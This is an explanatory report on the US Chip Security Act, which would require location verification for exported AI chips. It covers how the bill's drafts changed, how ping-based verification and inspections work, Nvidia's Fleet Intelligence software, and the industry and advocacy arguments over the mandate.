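# The Chip Security Act: Location Verification for Exported AI Chips

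## What is the Chip Security Act, and what would it require?

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would make location verification a condition of selling advanced artificial intelligence chips abroad. Location verification means having some way of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The bill would also require reports to the government when such chips go astray. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven co-sponsors, including the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster. Together with Huizenga, they make four Republicans and four Democrats. As of 6 December 2026, the bill was not law, though congressional leaders were moving to attach it to the National Defense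 Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill.

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once. These calculations make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The most common kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. Data centers usually buy the chips already installed in servers, often eight per server.

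Export controls are US rules that require a government license to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. Since 2022, the controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for a Georgetown University research center. However, the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

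The controls still apply after a chip's first sale, covering reexport from one foreign country to another and transfer to a new user within the same foreign country. A license application names a place and a user, but once the server arrives, BIS depends on company records, tips and occasional visits to check whether that information is still accurate. A buyer in a third country can resell the server, or a front company can order it in the first place. Moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow is called diversion.

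Tavenner puts the number of diverted chips in the hundreds of thousands and cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Because smugglers hide their trade, nobody can count the chips directly, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures.

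Prosecutions involve smaller quantities but provide more detail. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes allegations, apparently from that case, that the defendants staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. On 25 March the Justice Department announced a separate case accusing two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, much closer to the price of a server than of a single chip, so the 600 items were probably servers.

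### The bill as introduced

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) identifies the chips it covers by Export Control Classification Number, the code under which Commerce lists a controlled product. Code 3A090 is for chips above certain performance thresholds, and 4A090 is for computers and other products that contain them. The bill also covers 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which are for products that belong under another heading but perform at the same level, and any successor codes. Coverage depends only on classification, and the introduced bill has no exception for a powerful chip its maker sells for gaming.

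Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require every covered chip to carry a location verification mechanism before anyone exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code stored on a device), hardware or something physical. Commerce would choose the method, limited only to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so it could not require a technology still in the laboratory. The requirement would not apply to chips already abroad until someone moves them to another country or another user.

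The reporting duty has the same 180-day deadline. Anyone who holds a license or other authorization to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip must promptly tell the Under Secretary who heads BIS if they obtain credible information that the chip is somewhere other than the place named in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to. Tampering includes disabling or spoofing the location check. The clause does not require holders to look for such information.

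Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may" verify the ownership and location of any exported chip, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and require license holders to supply the information for that record. The Secretary could therefore build a complete register of American AI chips abroad, but the bill does not require one.

The Act would also require Commerce and the Defense Department to study what further mechanisms to add and report to Congress within a year of enactment. The study would have to cover ways to prevent tampering, verify what work a chip is doing, and change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illicitly. For each method, the departments would estimate the cost, any loss of performance, the risk of creating new security vulnerabilities, and what an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. If the Commerce Secretary judged any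 of the mechanisms appropriate, Commerce would have to require them within two years of finishing the study, or about three years after enactment.

Changing how an illicitly acquired chip functions could mean slowing it down or switching it off. Citing this provision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a security mechanism to disable chips altogether. The clause orders only a study, but the introduced bill would have required the Secretary to impose whatever the study found appropriate, which could have included a remote off switch. Later drafts explicitly disavowed that outcome.

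Under the last provision, Commerce and Defense would assess newly developed mechanisms every year, starting no later than two years after enactment and continuing for three more years. They would report to Congress on whether to add the new mechanisms or replace old ones with them. Each report would also include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that have the mechanisms. The sponsors evidently meant this as an inducement, since in the bill's opening declarations they anticipate larger and faster shipments to partner countries once smuggling becomes easier to detect.

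The House companion is almost identical in wording. The copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025), differs in substance only in that Commerce would do the studies without the Defense Department.

### How the text has changed

Three later texts rework these provisions. Two are substitutes, which replace a bill's entire wording, and the third is an amendment Huizenga filed to the House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA.

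| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | Committee substitute, March 2026 | Huizenga's NDAA amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods that count** | Any mechanism that verifies location | Inspections or inventories, company declarations, pings, other methods Commerce accepts | Same menu | Same menu |
| **Deadline for the mechanism** | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
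| **Who reports to BIS** | License or authorization holders | License or authorization holders | Left to Commerce's final rule | Left to Commerce's final rule |
| **What triggers a report** | Credible information of diversion or tampering | Credible information of diversion or tampering | A mechanism fails to confirm that the chip was not diverted | The same failure, but only if Commerce chooses to include the duty |
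| **Later mechanisms** | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| **Kill switch or geofencing** | No clause | Act does not direct Commerce to require either | Very probably the same clause | Act does not direct Commerce to require either |

The July 2025 draft, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced a list of methods for verifying a chip's location. One is periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. Another is company declarations that every chip is accounted for (the draft calls them "certifications", later versions "attestations"), which Commerce could accept only where an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. The list also includes pings, in which a landmark server, a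 trusted computer at a known place, times a chip's reply to a message. Commerce could approve other methods that verify location "with significant confidence". The bill had earlier seemed to require a tracking feature in every chip, but under this draft a company might be able to comply through on-site audits instead.

Huizenga's July draft also removed much of what had alarmed chip companies. It has a "rule of construction", an instruction to courts and officials on how to read the act, under which nothing in the act directs Commerce to require kill switches (remote commands that disable a chip), geofencing (which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality. The same passage disclaims any mandate for hardware-based location verification and exempts companies that only fabricate chips to someone else's design. This exemption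 would cover the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC but not Nvidia. Huizenga carried the scheme into a discussion draft of August 2025, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025).

The clause states only what the act does not order Commerce to do, so it is weaker than the ban on kill switches that people often describe. It does not limit what Commerce may do under older export-control law, and the June 2026 amendment makes this explicit in the same list by preserving the Secretary's other enforcement authority. A future Secretary who wanted geofencing would have to find the power in another law, but the act would not forbid the attempt. The clause is in both the July 2025 and June 2026 texts, so the committee's version between them very probably has it too.

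The substitute that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 made a less noticed change to what the mechanism must verify. The introduced bill required a mechanism that verifies location, while the committee's text requires one that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the main clauses. Under the committee's text, a company would not need to know which building a server is in if it could show that the server is not in China.

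The committee's text also made the trigger for reporting stricter. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring that BIS be notified whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once the company has had reasonable time to check or repair it. Under the introduced bill, a chip's failure to respond would not by itself have required anyone to act.

Rehman's main complaint is delay. If Congress enacted the committee's text in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be required by December 2027, rather than by June 2027 under the bill as introduced. The study of improvements would be due two years after enactment instead of one, and Commerce would then have two more years in which it could choose to require them. Rehman also points out that the inspections are "periodic" but need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could hide evidence before the auditors arrive. The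 dummy servers alleged by prosecutors make this concern plausible.

Under the committee's text, exporters would have to build the mechanisms into the supply chain, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Companies that need no license but take part in producing, selling or transferring the chips would have to give Commerce information on request, and the budget office expects them to have it readily available. It puts their costs below $214 million, the annual threshold for a large private-sector mandate. BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Such a small team for a task that could involve hundreds of thousands of chips suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

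Huizenga's amendment of 28 June 2026, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the one-year deadline but adds several steps before it. Commerce would begin a public assessment on the day of enactment, report its preferred mechanisms to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. The final requirement would apply only to the extent that it is consistent with the report's recommendations. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion. The amendment also narrows the definition of a covered chip to products designed or marketed for data centers, and excludes ordinary central processors and network switches.

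Other changes in the June amendment strengthen some parts of the bill and weaken others. The amendment extends the duty to supply information for Commerce's register from license holders to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. It also makes any violation a violation of the main export-control statute, with that statute's penalties. But it no longer requires the final rule to include a duty to inform BIS, replacing the committee's "includes" with "may include". The Secretary could also waive any requirement after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if the Secretary finds, among other things, that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness and that foreign chips outside the act are plentiful enough to undercut it.

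Less is known about the Senate's wording. In mid-July *Tech* (2026), a press item that Senator Jim Banks of Indiana posted on his website, cited unnamed sources who said the act would be in the manager's amendment to the Senate NDAA, the package of changes that the bill's leaders assemble. It described the act in one sentence, as requiring businesses to track their AI chips abroad. In November Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed facility inspections, company declarations and pings as the methods in the current draft, which match the options in the House version. Neither account covers deadlines or kill switches, or makes clear whether reports to BIS would be compulsory.

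As of 6 December 2026, the bill had no single current version. A committee has approved the March substitute, and the June amendment contains the most recent detailed wording, but Congress may enact something different from both. As late as 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), committee lawmakers were still seeking to include the chip measures in the defense package. Commentators still quote the bill as introduced, but it is the least reliable guide to the outcome.

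### A missing server in Malaysia

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the version of the bill. Suppose an American server maker gets a license to ship a server with eight covered chips to a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The license application names the building and the company that runs it. Five months after delivery, one of the server maker's engineers comes to replace a fan and finds that the server is gone from its rack.

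Under the introduced bill, the server maker must promptly report to the head of BIS because it holds the license and has credible information that the machine is not at the location given in the application. The Malaysian operator does not have to report because it holds no American license. Nvidia does not have to report either if it sold the chips to the server maker inside the United States and holds no license for the shipment. The duty to report might never have arisen if the engineer had not visited. The chips would carry a location check, but the bill does not specify who runs it or who sees the result. If the sale had not needed a license or other authorization, nobody would have had to report.

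Under the March 2026 substitute, what happens after a server is stolen depends mainly on the verification method in use. If Commerce has prescribed pings, the server's chips would stop answering the landmark server, perhaps within days of the theft. The responsible company would have a reasonable time to check for an innocent cause, such as a loose cable, and would then have to inform BIS. Commerce's final rule would determine whether that company is the server maker, Nvidia or someone else. If Commerce has chosen inspections, the missing server would be discovered at the next audit. A company declaration would suit an American cloud provider running its own machines in Johor much better than a Malaysian firm that bought the server, because the conditions on control focus on American companies.

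Under the June 2026 amendment, the sequence is the same until the last step. If Commerce leaves the optional reporting duty out of its rule, nobody would have to report a failed ping to BIS. BIS could still demand information from the server maker, the distributor and the data center's security contractor, but it would first need a reason to ask.

Now suppose the server turns up running at a different company in Kuala Lumpur. The introduced bill requires a report because both the location and the user are wrong. The two later texts require one only if someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, and a ping placing it in Malaysia would not show that. If the new holder is a reseller waiting to ship the server to China, BIS would get its first warning under those texts only after the server had left.

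## Can the location of an exported chip be verified?

An exporter can establish roughly where a chip is if the chip is running and connected to a network. The leading technique, ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the sender. The technique can only narrow a chip's position to an area many miles across, and it cannot locate a chip that is still in its crate.

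### How the timing works

A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that its maker built into it.
3. The chip sends the signed number back, and the server stops the clock when it arrives.
4. The server checks the signature and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

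The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance or replaying an old one. The signature, a form of attestation, shows that the answer came from that chip and not another computer closer to the server. Ordinary internet pings carry no signature, and *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018) describes how attackers can make ping delays look shorter as well as longer.

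Because the signal has to go out and come back, the bound is:

**distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 ms after sending a request, the signal has traveled at most 800 km in total, so the chip is within 400 km. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, a technology hub in southern China about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

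The strict bound uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a smuggler could use a radio link for part of the route, and radio signals travel through air at almost that speed. Under this bound, a 4 ms reply places the chip within 600 km of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 ms, more than four times too long to pass for a reply from a chip in Malaysia.

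Whoever controls the data center can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. Delay can therefore make a chip seem farther away but not nearer, so a smuggler cannot use it to make a chip in China look as if it never left Malaysia. If a chip in Johor took 30 ms to answer the Singapore server, the response time would show only that the chip was within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes Shenzhen. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that widening the possible area in this way would itself look suspicious.

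### How precise the answer is

Honest replies take longer than the physical minimum because cables take detours, routers queue messages, and the server's software adds time. The checker therefore has to set a time limit loose enough for honest chips to pass, and a cheater with a faster connection can exploit the slack. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), each millisecond of slack gives a cheater about 100 km in which to hide the chip.

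The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* assumes that messages on a real network take 0.03 ms per kilometer, six times as long as in a straight run of fiber. An honest chip would then have to be within 100 km of the landmark server to answer in 6 ms, while a cheater with a perfect direct line could do so from 600 km away.

The remedy is to put landmark servers close to the chips, and to use several so that the permitted circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

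The precision the government needs depends on how far the chip is from China. For a data center in Johor, which is far away, a few extra milliseconds hardly matter. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 1.5 ms to rule out China, and delays from internet traffic could easily take that long.

Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports the figure secondhand, from another news outlet. Light in fiber travels 20 miles (about 32 km) and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy must require a nearby landmark and a very clean connection. Even then, a ping could not reliably tell a data center in Johor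 Bahru from one in central Singapore, across the strait.

A ping would therefore not detect that a chip had moved across town. Such a move matters under the bill as introduced, but not under the committee's narrower test, which covers only diversion to a destination of concern. For most of Southeast Asia, even an error of several hundred kilometers would not change the result of that test.

### Pings, inspections and paperwork

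Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the alternatives in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they examined physical, mail and video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, as well as pings.

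Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. This is a problem for the company declarations that the later texts would accept, because a company would presumably rely on its own inventory tools to make them.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is a strong result for a model, though nobody can measure smugglers' behavior well. The team recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on its leads.

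Avellar and Grunewald (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* using a different approach. They looked for methods that the government or companies could put in place within about a year, and rated each for maturity and effectiveness.

| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Cost | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pings** | Novel | High | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | A running chip outside its permitted area | Limited view of chips before installation |
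| **On-site inspections** | Established | High | High, mostly labor | Missing or fake chips on the day of the visit | Staged equipment |
| **Remote video inspections** | Relatively established | Medium | Lower than a visit | Missing chips, as seen on camera | AI-generated video |
| **Random return requests** | Novel | High | Probably lower than a visit, but embassies need storage and trained staff | A chip that its holder cannot produce in a day or two | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
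| **Export document and inventory-record checks** | Relatively established | Low | Software could do much of the review | Direct sales to prohibited buyers, or quantities that do not match | Forged papers and later resales |

The ping costs come from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that made an early case for the method. Grunewald works at the same think tank, so the two papers' estimates are not independent. The estimates also cover only firmware and servers, not the staff who would investigate each alarm. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". But the top estimate for a year of landmark servers equals the price of only about 44 smuggled servers, at the roughly $283,000 each implied by the Justice Department's March 2026 case.

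Avellar and Grunewald rate random requests for owners to send in chips as highly effective. They propose that BIS name a chip by its serial number and give its holder perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. CSET, however, considers inspections by mail insufficiently secure. Its caution seems justified, because a courier can fly a smuggled chip from southern China to Singapore in an afternoon. The requests would still burden smugglers, who would have to pull a chip out of a working cluster each time.

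Inspections work even on chips that are switched off, but inspectors can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald note that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that, in addition to the use of dummy servers, one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during a visit. They suggest that inspectors check credentials in advance and confirm that the machines work. A stronger test would be to power on a chip and have it prove its identity with its built-in key, which a box with a counterfeit label could not do.

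*5G CATS* (Rajaraman et al., November 2026) proposes a more ambitious design for later chips, with a 5G radio inside the chip's package so that the timed message bypasses the owner's computer and the public internet. In the paper's simulations, the system rejected every reply relayed over fiber from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it did not reliably catch relays until they were 2,000 km away. No one has built the hardware, and every approved site would need its own 5G cell. The chip would also stop computing whenever it failed to renew its permission. The later drafts state that the act does not direct Commerce to require this kind of control.

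### What a ping can miss

A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also have failed, gone into storage or lost its connection. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop responding each year for innocent reasons, not counting power cuts and network faults. A missing response is therefore a reason to investigate, and people still have to do the investigating.

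Smugglers can also divert chips before anyone installs them. A ping system cannot locate a server while it is on a ship or in a warehouse, and a server that goes straight to China may never contact a landmark. A register of when each chip should come online would eventually show that one was missing, but by then the chip could have been in use for weeks.

The scheme depends on each chip's key remaining secret. Someone who extracted the key could have another device near the landmark answer in the chip's place, and the timing would look normal. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method recognized the same chips again with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

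Where landmark servers are sparse, the time limit has to be loose. An attacker who took control of a server could also falsify its measurements. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. This would also avoid asking a chip designer to police its own customers.

A successful ping shows only where a chip was at that moment. Its holder could move it between checks, though this becomes impractical if checks happen daily at unpredictable times. Yearly inspections leave a much longer gap.

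A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company could rent computing power over the internet from a server that never leaves Malaysia, and the server would pass every location check. Such remote use matters for the act's purpose, but it is a different problem from smuggling.

CSET judges overall that location verification would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Andrew Lohn, who leads another CSET team, had expressed more enthusiasm before the report appeared. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), he told a congressional commission that the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifices even if smugglers can circumvent the checks.

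### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells customers a partial version of such a system. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that monitors how chips perform across data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips were in. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

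According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the software combines telemetry, which is data that servers report about their own condition, with communication delay. Landmark servers also collect this kind of delay evidence. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's version times messages to servers that Nvidia runs.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the tool would become mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that it covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that its records would be used in BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

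A trial on 100,000 chips is a serious test of the software but weaker evidence about smuggling. The trial covered fewer than a quarter as many chips as the estimated 450,000 that were smuggled, and the customers who installed the tool voluntarily probably had the least to hide. The new requirement is a better test because it applies to companies that had chosen not to install the tool, though it may still not cover a front company that buys a few servers through a reseller.

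Nvidia left out much of what a regulator would want to know. Voltgrid News pointed out that the company gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for operators that refuse. Nvidia did not say how many chips it has sold in total, so nobody can calculate what share the 100,000 represents. It also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit.

Location verification may not cover older chips. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But Avellar and Grunewald describe a rudimentary ping system that worked on the H100, which is older than both. The restriction therefore seems to come more from Nvidia's current software than from the chips.

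Rajaraman and colleagues object that the operator, who is the party under suspicion, installs the monitoring software and can disable or remove it. Making the software a condition of sale helps only if Nvidia notices when a customer's chips stop reporting and responds.

### The claim that tracking is infeasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." "Untested" is partly fair. Engineers have prototyped pings and Nvidia has deployed its own software, but nobody has published a trial of a full system against people trying to defeat it. The claim that the mandates may be infeasible is much harder to defend now that Nvidia requires location checks from a whole class of customers.

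Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that real-time tracking cannot work at scale. Its example is a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, but it does not show that the government could not learn that the GPU is in Singapore.

Engineers who favor location tracking expect it to require little work. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers he thought Nvidia could add the feature with a firmware update, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate. AI Frontiers also reported that Nvidia had acknowledged that a system sending limited telemetry, including location, would be technically feasible.

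Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia went further in private. In an interview published on 12 November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports his admission that they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm the account, and Foster has an obvious interest in it being true. His account became easier to believe 18 days after the interview was published, when Nvidia required its overseas neocloud customers to use Fleet Intelligence.

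## What are the arguments for and against the mandate?

Congress might be wrong to require a location check even if engineers can build a reliable one. Chip companies and their trade groups argue that a mandate would weaken security, drive away foreign buyers and cost more than its benefits justify. The act's supporters include AI-safety advocates, the Heritage Foundation and companies whose business is tracking shipments.

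### Security and customer data

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and he argues that a built-in way to disable them would be a single point of failure that hackers could also use. He cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found flaws that could let others tamper with it.

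Reber objects to hardware that can shut a chip down, and he never mentions location checks. He also makes an exception for some software, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

*The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, uses that exception to answer the comparison with the Clipper Chip. A ping can run in software, over the same attestation channels that customers already use, and it includes no command that could slow or stop the chip. It also doesn't give anyone access to the data being processed. The comparison fails on this point, because the Clipper Chip was notorious for being designed to let the government read private messages.

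The group overstates two points in its reply. It claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the later drafts say only that the act does not direct Commerce to require them. It also says that the chip's owner would control the software, but then an owner who was smuggling the chip could turn the check off. An effective mandate has to take some control away from the customer, so it cannot fit Reber's exception for optional features. Nvidia could therefore sell location software and oppose a mandate without contradicting itself, at least until it made its own software compulsory for some customers.

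Fear of a kill switch had some basis. Before the House bill appeared, Foster described a broader plan in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that would have required regulators to write rules for tracking chips and stopping unlicensed ones from booting up. The introduced bill required only tracking, but it ordered a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function.

A location check on its own probably adds a small security weakness, because the chip has to run extra code that answers outside messages, and a bug in that code could let an attacker in. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a skeptical analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes this argument about any chip that reports to an outside server. The added risk should be slight for a data center that already sends out telemetry. It would be much larger for an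 "air-gapped" site, which has no outside connection and would have to open one. Later drafts of the bill would let such sites use inspections or company declarations instead. The remaining disagreement is factual, and an independent audit of the code could settle most of it.

Pings also reveal little about customers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that they would show "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". The register that Commerce could build is more sensitive, because it would record where each chip is and who uses it, so anyone who stole it could locate American AI chips around the world. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless the companies found a problem, but the act would let Commerce demand it for the register.

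Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, raised another privacy objection in March 2026 in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. The act's study of future mechanisms would cover "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing. Flynn argues that even alluding to reports on this would alarm foreign customers. This objection is stronger than the one to pings, because checking what a chip is computing has to reveal something about the computation. The act would not require these checks at first, but Commerce could require them later.

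### Trust and foreign sales

Flynn calls allies' existing worries about American technology "unfounded", but he expects them to affect purchases anyway. ITI (2025) warned Congress in a September letter that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". If buyers believe that Washington is watching them, Nvidia could lose sales even if the software has no security flaws.

CSIS, a think tank, compares the chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have canceled or reconsidered purchases of the jet, partly over fears that the United States could control the planes through their software. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to benefit from similar fears, even if their products are no better.

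The comparison with the F-35 is weaker than it looks, because a country that turns down the jet can buy another capable one, while buyers of AI chips have had fewer good alternatives. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were "still far better than anything that China can produce domestically". Customers would have to object strongly to tracking before they gave up that advantage. The objection could become stronger as Chinese chips improve. Neither ITI nor CSIS estimates how many sales chipmakers would lose under the act.

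China has already shown how it might use the issue. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users or be shut down remotely. The Trump administration had agreed only weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

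The episode shows that talk of tracking can cause Nvidia trouble in China before any law requires it. But it is limited evidence about the act's effects, because Beijing made the accusation when there was no mandate and could do so again if the bill failed. China also has its own reasons to steer buyers toward domestic chips. The reaction of data centers in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil matters more, because the act would check their chips.

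Foreign buyers soon had another reason for suspicion. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers, some in the packaging and some inside the servers. Rejecting the act would not end such tracking, and customers might well prefer a check that the law describes openly.

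Supporters believe location checks would increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without them, the US government must either block exports to countries where smuggling is common or let smuggling continue. If officials could see that chips stayed in place, they could approve more shipments. The bill's lead sponsors made the same case to the Commerce Secretary in a March 2026 letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). They conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but said the checks would "open new markets".

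The first half of this argument came true in November 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. Verified locations would give BIS a reason to approve those licenses, but the act would not require it to. The introduced bill provides only for reports that may recommend looser controls, so the extra sales depend on decisions that future officials may not make.

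### Cost and timing

In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome," according to Transformer. They asked for a full technical review, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, before Congress imposed any requirements. In March 2026, the association called the mandates untested and potentially infeasible in another letter.

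The Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects to the demand that the technology first be "validated at a global deployment scale", because companies that refuse to deploy a system can always say that nobody has tested it widely. That is a fair reply to the demand for worldwide proof, but it does not rule out a smaller trial against people trying to cheat. CSET proposes a compromise in which each company initially chooses its own method. After a testing period, BIS could mandate whatever had worked best or leave the choice open. The later drafts allow something similar by listing acceptable methods, but they set no trial period.

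Cost estimates vary because people have different systems in mind. CSIS says that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million and that major design changes usually take two to three years. But the $500 million covers the design of a whole chip, which is far more than adding a location check, and the later drafts do not mandate location hardware. For pings, CSIS uses the same low figures as IAPS, which estimated that the work could take as little as six months.

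CSIS makes a stronger case about the costs that come after the engineering. Companies would have to run audits, investigate alarms and coordinate their lawyers, engineers and sales staff. These costs depend largely on how many false alarms the system produces, which nobody will know before a trial run.

Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technologies also endorsed the act in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026. Their two main arguments were that it would close gaps in export controls and make American chip companies more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, which relies on an NBC News report. The OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) describes the companies as a coalition of technology-tracking firms.

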